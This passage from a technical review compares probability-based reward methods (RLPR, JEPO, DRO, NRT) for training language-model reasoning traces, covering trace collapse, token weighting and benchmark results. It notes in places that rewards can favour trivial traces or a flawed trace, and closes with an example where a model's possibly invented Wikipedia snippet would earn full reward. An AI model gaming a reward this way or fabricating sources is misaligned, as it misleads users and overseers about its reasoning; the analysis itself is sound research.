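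The warm start was also meant to address a worry that the answer term overpowers the trace term. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) shows that even without any reward, reasoning models can quickly stop writing traces when fine-tuned on ordinary data that lacks them, although masking part of the training loss preserves much of this behaviour. The answer term affects traces less directly, because it trains the model only on the tokens after the trace and never trains it to skip the trace.

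### Traces that stayed long under the geometric mean

Wang and colleagues tracked reasoning traces while training two Llama base models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on reference answers averaging 416 tokens. Under their version of RLPR, which uses the mean token probability, the traces soon became short and repetitive. A language model judged 100 traces from each checkpoint and consistently gave them low marks for reasoning. Under the geometric mean, traces stayed long and varied, and their quality remained steady or improved.

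In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a good coaching course with seven modules. The RLPR model's trace contains only a proposal to break down the key factors in choosing such a course. The geometric-mean model's trace also lists factors, including the curriculum, the instructors and reviews.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shortening to easy tokens, which keep the mean token probability high even after a trivial trace. Some arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose one trace raises a single hard token of a 416-token reference from 0.01 to 0.05, while another raises 400 easy tokens from 0.970 to 0.975. The second trace gains 50 times as much mean token probability, but only 1.3 times as much log-probability. Mean token probability therefore favors a vague trace that makes easy tokens slightly likelier much more strongly than log-probability does.

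They also cite the geometric mean's sensitivity to a single unlikely token as a cause, but that sensitivity is weak in long references. If 415 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 0.0001, the geometric mean is still 0.88.

The choice of formula cannot be the whole explanation. The geometric mean ranks traces exactly as the mean log-probability does, and in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, traces shrank to between 9 and 14 tokens under the mean log-probability.

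The mean token probability doesn't always shorten traces either. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on RLPR's own data, which has short references. They report that traces tend to grow during training, and that long traces for the same prompt get nearly identical rewards whether or not their reasoning is sound. To address this, they penalize length, but only when all the traces in a group are long and have similar rewards. Combined with a new way of selecting prompts, the penalty raised average accuracy on seven tests from 56.2% to 58.0%. When they applied it from the start instead of after 160 steps, scores on three tests fell by 5 to 9 points. A short reference has few easy tokens that can raise a trivial trace's reward, which may be why RLPR's traces grow here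 but collapse in the other setting.

### What differs between the two studies

At least three differences could explain why traces survived under the geometric mean but not under the mean log-probability.

Wang and colleagues trained base models, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to answer directly, so a trace may disrupt its predictions more. (The main text by Wang and colleagues says that all methods started from untuned models, but an appendix mentions starting from a fine-tuned one.)

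Wang and colleagues also clip negative gains over the no-trace baseline to zero. If most traces score below that baseline at first, an unclipped reward favours those that fall least below it, which are often the shortest. Clipping removes that incentive. The table shows standardised advantages for an invented group of four traces.

| Trace length | Gain over no trace | Advantage without clipping | Advantage with clipping |
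|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | −0.20 | −1.50 | −0.58 |
| 200 tokens | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| 10 tokens | −0.01 | +0.78 | −0.58 |
| 400 tokens | +0.01 | +1.02 | +1.73 |

By the covariance formula, average length falls without clipping and rises with clipping. But clipping alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues also used it in their RLPR runs, and those traces still collapsed.

The third difference is standardisation, which strengthens the trace term but not the answer term. If two traces for a long reference differ by 0.01 in mean log-probability, standardising increases the strength of the trace term relative to the answer term about a hundredfold compared with RLOO. This might let the model learn to write useful traces before the answer term makes them unnecessary, but it would also speed up the collapse if short traces still scored better.

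No experiment has isolated any of these differences, and the studies also differ in their data, batch sizes and format training. Wang and colleagues trained models on the total log-probability with the same clipping and standardisation, which gives the same advantages as the mean log-probability. The lengths of those traces would show whether log rewards still cause a collapse under these conditions, but the published plots don't include them.

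### Longer training on proofs

JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning when Tang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models on most of a set of 58,088 proofs and tested how well the models predicted the rest. This held for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that JEPO eventually overtakes fine-tuning in these runs, and suggest that the longer training made the difference. The published curves don't quite show this, because they leave out the initial phase, when every run improved sharply, and JEPO is ahead after that at the same number of passes through the data. JEPO still needs much more computation per pass, because the model writes four traces for every proof. These runs also used a learning rate 25 times lower than in the experiments of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, and batches of 64 or 128 prompts instead of 8.

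Tang and colleagues do not report trace lengths, but they describe the traces for long answers as high-level outlines, so the traces had presumably not vanished. It is less clear that the outlines caused the improvement. Training on the same proof after several different traces adds variety, which could reduce overfitting even if the traces contained no useful reasoning. When the researchers removed the answer term, the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off at a worse score. They did not report the opposite test, keeping the answer term without training the traces. No one graded any proofs the models wrote.

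The method also worked poorly on proofs when Tang and colleagues divided the log-probability by the reference length. In JEPO, this division changes how much credit each trace gets as well as the scale of the reward, because the formula averages probabilities over the group before taking the logarithm. Suppose two traces for a 400-token proof differ by 0.01 nats per token. Their total log-probabilities differ by 4 nats, so the better trace gets 98% of the answer term. After the division, the two traces split the answer term almost equally.

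## Can the reward be weighted towards the tokens that reasoning affects?

Sums and plain averages count every reference token equally, so a decisive number gets no more weight than the full stop after it. DRO instead gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies from trace to trace, and some variants of NRT give more weight to tokens that are hard for the model to predict without a trace. In each method's own experiments, the weighted reward beat the mean token probability on every dataset or model, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

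### How DRO computes its weights

DRO's reward is called the Reasoning Reflection Reward. It needs no more forward passes than the mean token probability does. With 16 traces per prompt, the program has 16 probabilities for every reference token, and Xu and colleagues turn them into rewards in four steps:

1. For each reference token j, compute σⱼ, the standard deviation of its probability across the traces.
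2. Turn the standard deviations into weights with a softmax: wⱼ = e^(ωσⱼ) / (e^(ωσ₁) + … + e^(ωσₙ)). The weights add up to 1. The setting ω controls how much they favour variable tokens, and at ω = 0 they are all equal.
3. Clip each probability, raising anything below about 0.05 to that level and lowering anything above about 0.85 to that level.
4. For each trace, multiply the clipped probabilities by the weights and add them up.

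Clipping removes small fluctuations in tokens the model already predicts well, and in very unlikely tokens, which mostly reflect differences in style. Xu and colleagues chose a softmax because dividing each σⱼ by their sum would give the variable tokens too much weight.

Suppose the reference is "Profits fell markedly" followed by a full stop, and the reasoning has to work out whether profits rose or fell. The table gives invented probabilities for four traces.

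| Reference token | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D | σ | Weight at ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.056 | 0.232 |
| fell | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.224 | 0.325 |
| markedly | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.213 |
| Full stop | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.052 | 0.231 |

These probabilities give the following rewards.

| Reward | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D |
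|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.578 | 0.505 | 0.533 | 0.460 |
| Clipped, equal weights | 0.575 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.438 |
| Clipped and weighted | 0.606 | 0.529 | 0.499 | 0.422 |

Trace B makes "fell" more likely than trace C does, but the mean token probability ranks C higher because C makes each of the other tokens slightly more likely. Clipping removes the variation in the probabilities of "markedly" and the full stop, which puts B ahead by 0.0125. The weights increase that lead to 0.030.

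### How strongly the weights favour variable tokens

Xu and colleagues set ω between 1 and 2, which makes the weighting mild. The standard deviation of a probability cannot exceed 0.5, so even at ω = 2, no token can get more than 2.7 times another token's weight. Suppose a 258-token reference, the average length in ParaRev, has six reasoning-dependent tokens with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the rest have 0.02. Weighting at ω = 2 raises the six tokens' share of the total weight only from 2.3% to 4.0%.

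This is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that values of ω above 4 concentrate the weight on a tiny set of tokens and magnify noise. At ω = 4, the six tokens would still have less than 7% of the weight. Perhaps the program takes the standard deviation of log-probabilities, as in the paper's illustration of the method, rather than of probabilities, as in its formula. If the six tokens had a standard deviation of 2 nats and the rest 0.1, the six would get 52% of the weight at ω = 2.

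On the log scale, a rare style token could get a very large weight. But if its probability stayed below 0.05 after every trace, clipping would give it the same value each time, so it could not change the ranking of the traces.

### DRO's training results

Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ParaRev, RaR-Medicine and ContractNLI, and a 7-billion-parameter model on FinQA. They used GRPO for every reward and treated the reward as a constant, so there was no answer term. This isolates the effect of the reward on the traces better than comparisons where the model also learns directly from the reference tokens.

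For paragraph revision and medical questions, the score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the untrained one, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini. The contract score is macro-F1, which averages a measure of classification accuracy over the three labels. The finance score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
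| None (untrained model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Clipped, equal weights | 55.1 | 53.4 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| Clipped and weighted | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |

The weighted reward scored highest on all four datasets. On ParaRev it beat the mean token probability by 3.5 points; clipping accounts for 0.8 of these and the weights for 2.7. On the medical questions, clipping contributed slightly more than the weights. Xu and colleagues give one score per setting and no spread across training runs, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

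Switching from log-probabilities to probabilities made more difference than adding weights. The switch added 4.8 points on ParaRev, 4.3 on RaR-Medicine and 4.6 on ContractNLI. This fits the simulation of dilution, in which unlikely style tokens made the mean log-probability the noisiest of the three rewards. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a near-tie on long answers, perhaps because their models also had an answer term to learn from.

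On FinQA, where references are short, the weighted reward gained only 0.3 points over the mean token probability. Xu and colleagues also expect a smaller benefit on ContractNLI because most tokens in its structured files have stable, high probabilities. Such tokens do little harm under GRPO, so this need not conflict with their account of dilution, even though these references have the smallest share of reasoning-dependent tokens. The gain on ContractNLI was 2.4 points, which isn't small, though macro-F1 and win rates are hard to compare.

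Weighting also made training faster. The table shows how many steps the mean token probability needed to reach its best result, and how many the weighted reward needed to reach the same level.

| Dataset | Mean token probability | Weighted reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRev | 288 | 96 | 3.0 |
| RaR-Medicine | 256 | 128 | 2.0 |
| ContractNLI | 320 | 208 | 1.5 |
| FinQA | 384 | 320 | 1.2 |

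Xu and colleagues describe this as two to three times fewer steps on the first three datasets, but on ContractNLI the ratio is only about 1.5. With longer training, performance eventually collapsed under both rewards. It collapsed slightly earlier under the weighted one, probably because the weights enlarge differences between traces even when none of the traces is good.

### Checks on the final answer

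To prevent this, DRO checks the answers the model writes after its traces. The model first proposes yes-or-no criteria from the prompt and the reference. DRO then keeps a group of responses only if at least one response meets each criterion and every response in the top quarter by reward meets at least 60% of the criteria. This filter raised the win rate from 57.8% to 61.6% on ParaRev and from 54.2% to 56.1% on RaR-Medicine, about as much as the weights and clipping together added.

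The checks helped only as a filter. When Xu and colleagues turned the criteria into a score and averaged it with the weighted reward, the win rates fell to 54.6% and 52.1%, and the model again stopped revising paragraphs.

The full system, with these checks and the prompt filter, scored 63.7% on ParaRev and 57.6% on RaR-Medicine. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references scored 43.1% and 49.7%, so it made the paragraph revisions worse. Training the model to match a much larger model's predictions gave 53.6% and 53.1%.

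The gains do not seem to come from copying the references' wording. Xu and colleagues trained another model on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference. On ParaRev, that model's overlap rose from 56.4% to 77.2%, but it won only 40.8% of comparisons with the untrained model. The full DRO system raised overlap only to 61.7%.

Reference quality still matters. With references written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of humans, the full system's win rates were 57.4% and 55.1%. The Claude answers themselves won 58.9% and 56.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, so the trained model came close to the quality of its references.

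### NRT's weights

Wang and colleagues set each reference token's weight from p, the probability the model gives that token after an empty trace. One version of their method uses a weight of 1/p and another uses −log p. The reward is the sum, over the reference, of each token's weight times its probability after the reasoning trace. They then clip the reward's gain over the no-trace score and standardise it, as with their other rewards.

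| Probability without a trace | Weight 1/p | Weight −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.91 |

Weights of −log p almost eliminate easy tokens, while weights of 1/p never fall below 1 and grow faster as p approaches 0. Suppose a 416-token reference has 400 easy tokens, each with a probability of 0.97 without a trace, and 16 hard ones, each with a probability of 0.1. The hard tokens get 3.8% of the weight in a plain average, 28% with 1/p and 75% with −log p.

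With a weight of 1/p, very unlikely tokens can dominate the reward, because each token contributes the factor by which the trace has multiplied its probability. Raising the probability of an odd spelling from 0.00001 to 0.001 increases its contribution from 1 to 100, while raising that of a decisive token from 0.1 to 0.9 increases its contribution only from 1 to 9.

The weights also change the answer term, which NRT keeps. If the traces make no difference yet, the token weights in the answer term for this reference add up to 416 with 1/p, the same as with the total log-probability. The sum is about 16 with −log p, and slightly less than 1 with the mean token probability or the geometric mean. These sums use the formulas as printed. The versions therefore differ in how strongly they train the model to imitate the reference, as well as in which traces they reward.

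### NRT's results on three base models

Wang and colleagues compared the rewards by each trained model's average score on nine benchmarks of general reasoning, question answering, mathematics, code and instruction following.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Total log-probability | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Sequence probability | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
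| Mean token probability | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric-mean probability | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Weighted by 1/p | 38.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Weighted by −log p | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

(For both Llama models, the printed averages are roughly two points higher than the mean of the nine printed scores. Recalculating them leaves the order of the methods unchanged.)

Both weighted rewards beat the mean token probability on every model, by between 2.3 and 5.4 points. The evidence that weighting beats the geometric mean is weaker. Weighting by −log p scored highest on both Llama models, but the geometric mean beat both weighted rewards on Mistral and beat weighting by 1/p on the larger Llama model. Wang and colleagues write that the weighted versions consistently gave the best results, but their Mistral scores contradict this.

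However, the Mistral result depends heavily on one benchmark, the reading-comprehension test DROP. On it, the geometric mean scored 46.6, compared with 40.0 for 1/p and 30.6 for −log p. Without DROP, the averages would be 47.1 for the geometric mean, 47.6 for 1/p and 48.3 for −log p. The two weighted versions also differ widely on DROP with the larger Llama model, where 1/p scored 34.5 and −log p scored 52.2. Because scores on a single test can vary this much, differences of a point or so in the overall average are weak evidence about the formulas.

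Other gains are too large to dismiss this way. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the larger Llama model scored 29.0 after supervised fine-tuning, 65.0 with the mean token probability, 70.3 with the geometric mean and 76.0 with −log p.

Among the plain rewards, the geometric mean scored 3.2, 9.4 and 5.9 points higher than the total log-probability on the three models, even though both rank a prompt's traces in the same order. They differ mainly in the answer term, which is much stronger under the total. More than half of the gap on Mistral comes from GSM8K, where the total log-probability scored 8.3 and the geometric mean 57.0. The stronger answer term may have trained the model to answer directly instead of working through the arithmetic.

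But strong imitation is not always harmful. The answer term for 1/p is about as large as the one for total log-probability, yet 1/p scored 62.0 on the same test. No experiment varied the trace weights and the answer term separately.

The 1/p weights did improve predictions of the hardest tokens, where neither the mean token probability nor the geometric mean had helped noticeably. The model trained with 1/p assigned these tokens up to 15% more probability than the fine-tuned model did, for example 0.115 instead of 0.10. Better reasoning may not have caused the improvement, since the answer term also gives these tokens much more weight under 1/p than under either mean.

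### Variable tokens and hard tokens

DRO and NRT would often pick out the same tokens. For example, a number that the model can work out but can't guess is hard to predict without a reasoning trace, and its probability varies with the quality of the reasoning. The two methods weight other tokens differently.

In the table, a token's influence is how much variation it adds to the reward, measured as its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its probability across traces. The probabilities are invented. DRO's weights use ω = 2 and are not scaled to add up to 1, and the table leaves out clipping. Values can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

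| Token | Probability without a trace | Standard deviation | Influence, DRO | Influence, −log p | Influence, 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number that reasoning can determine | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| Rare spelling | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Easy word that some traces make unlikely | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.32 |
| Synonym that depends on the trace's tone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

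NRT gives its greatest weight to the rare spelling, although no reasoning could predict it. With −log p weights, this does little harm to the ranking of traces, because the spelling's probability barely changes from trace to trace. With 1/p weights, the spelling has a sixth as much influence as the decisive number, and a reference with several such tokens could get a noisy reward.

The easy word shows a weakness of NRT. Suppose the model would answer correctly without reasoning, but some traces lead it to the wrong conclusion. DRO gives this token a high weight because its probability varies across traces. NRT's −log p weight gives it almost no influence, so the reward hardly penalizes traces that make the model worse at something it already knew.

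Neither method handles the synonym well. Its probability varies because some traces happen to use similar vocabulary, and a standard deviation cannot show whether tone or reasoning caused the variation. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* uses variation across traces to find the tokens that reasoning affects, which works only if most of that variation comes from the reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, notes that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit. Reweighting the tokens of a single reference does not fix this, because the other acceptable wordings are still missing.

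### Weighting the tokens a model generates

Yang and colleagues' August 2026 survey gives DRO as the example of weighting reference tokens. Much of the later work on token weights applies them to the tokens a model generates, which changes which parts of a response training reinforces, not how a reference answer is scored. DRO does this too, by limiting its updates to the 30–50% of trace tokens where the model was most uncertain.

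*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026) weights generated tokens by the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest candidates. Tokens with a small gap get more of a reward and less of a penalty. The paper argues that entropy is a poor way to find important decisions, because a token with one very likely candidate and many unlikely alternatives can have high entropy. A similar objection might apply to NRT's weights, which depend only on the reference token's probability. A probability of 0.3 could mean that the model is choosing between a right and a wrong conclusion, or that it has several equally good phrasings.

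*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) uses the method closest to DRO. It trains agents on corrected versions of their own attempts and gives more weight to tokens whose probability changes substantially when a correction prompt replaces the original prompt. In a telecom support task, the highlighted tokens included "Instead", which marked a change of plan, and the words that told the agent to guide the user through a repair. These are sensible choices, but they come from one illustration.

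The results in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) are less encouraging. The paper compares the probabilities of tokens in 400 reasoning traces when the prompt contains a correct solution and when it contains an incorrect one. The most common tokens with large shifts in probability were sentence openers and punctuation, such as "The", "So", "But" and full stops. Five of the eight most common tokens with almost no shift were digits. Many of those digits probably just repeat earlier steps, and the tokens come from reasoning traces rather than reference answers. Still, the result suggests that a token's sensitivity to context can reflect how a text is organised more than whether its content is right.

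Unweighted rewards also remain in use. In *OPOD* (2026), a teacher model scores the correct answer with and without a student's trace, and the reasoning reward is the increase in the answer's total log-probability when the trace is included.

### Noisy weights and flawed traces

DRO estimates each token's standard deviation from the same 16 traces it is scoring. If a token's probabilities are roughly normally distributed, an estimate from 16 traces is typically off by about 18%, and one from 4 traces by about 41%. These errors matter more when the weighting is sharper. At ω = 2, an 18% error changes a token's weight by about 8% if the standard deviation is 0.2 on the probability scale, but by a factor of two if it is 2 nats on the log scale.

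A single unusual trace can also raise a token's weight and then benefit from the increase. Suppose 15 traces give a wording token a probability of 0.5 and one gives it 0.9 because it happened to use the same word. At ω = 2, that one trace raises the token's weight by about 21% relative to a token that doesn't vary, and only that trace gains from the increase. NRT avoids this problem because it computes its weights from a single pass without a trace.

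Kao and colleagues found nearly identical rewards for long traces, which suggests another difficulty for DRO. If each reference token's probability settles into a narrow range, all the standard deviations approach zero and the softmax gives the tokens nearly equal weights.

Sharper weights would emphasize reasoning-dependent tokens more, but the reward would then depend on very few of them. In the paragraph-revision case study, only three tokens were informative, and one of them was "gives". If those tokens carried most of the weight, a trace that led the model to write "presents" instead of "gives" could lose much of its reward even if it was no worse.

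Weighting also doesn't make the reward measure whether a trace's reasoning is sound. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can be higher for a flawed trace that happens to make the reference more likely, and their yes-or-no criteria apply only to the final answer. Wang and colleagues' Louis Braille example shows how this might happen. The model trained with 1/p wrote a trace that supported the correct year with what it presented as a snippet from Wikipedia. It then gave that year a probability of 0.504, the highest of any model in the example. The reward would have been just as high if the model had invented the snippet.
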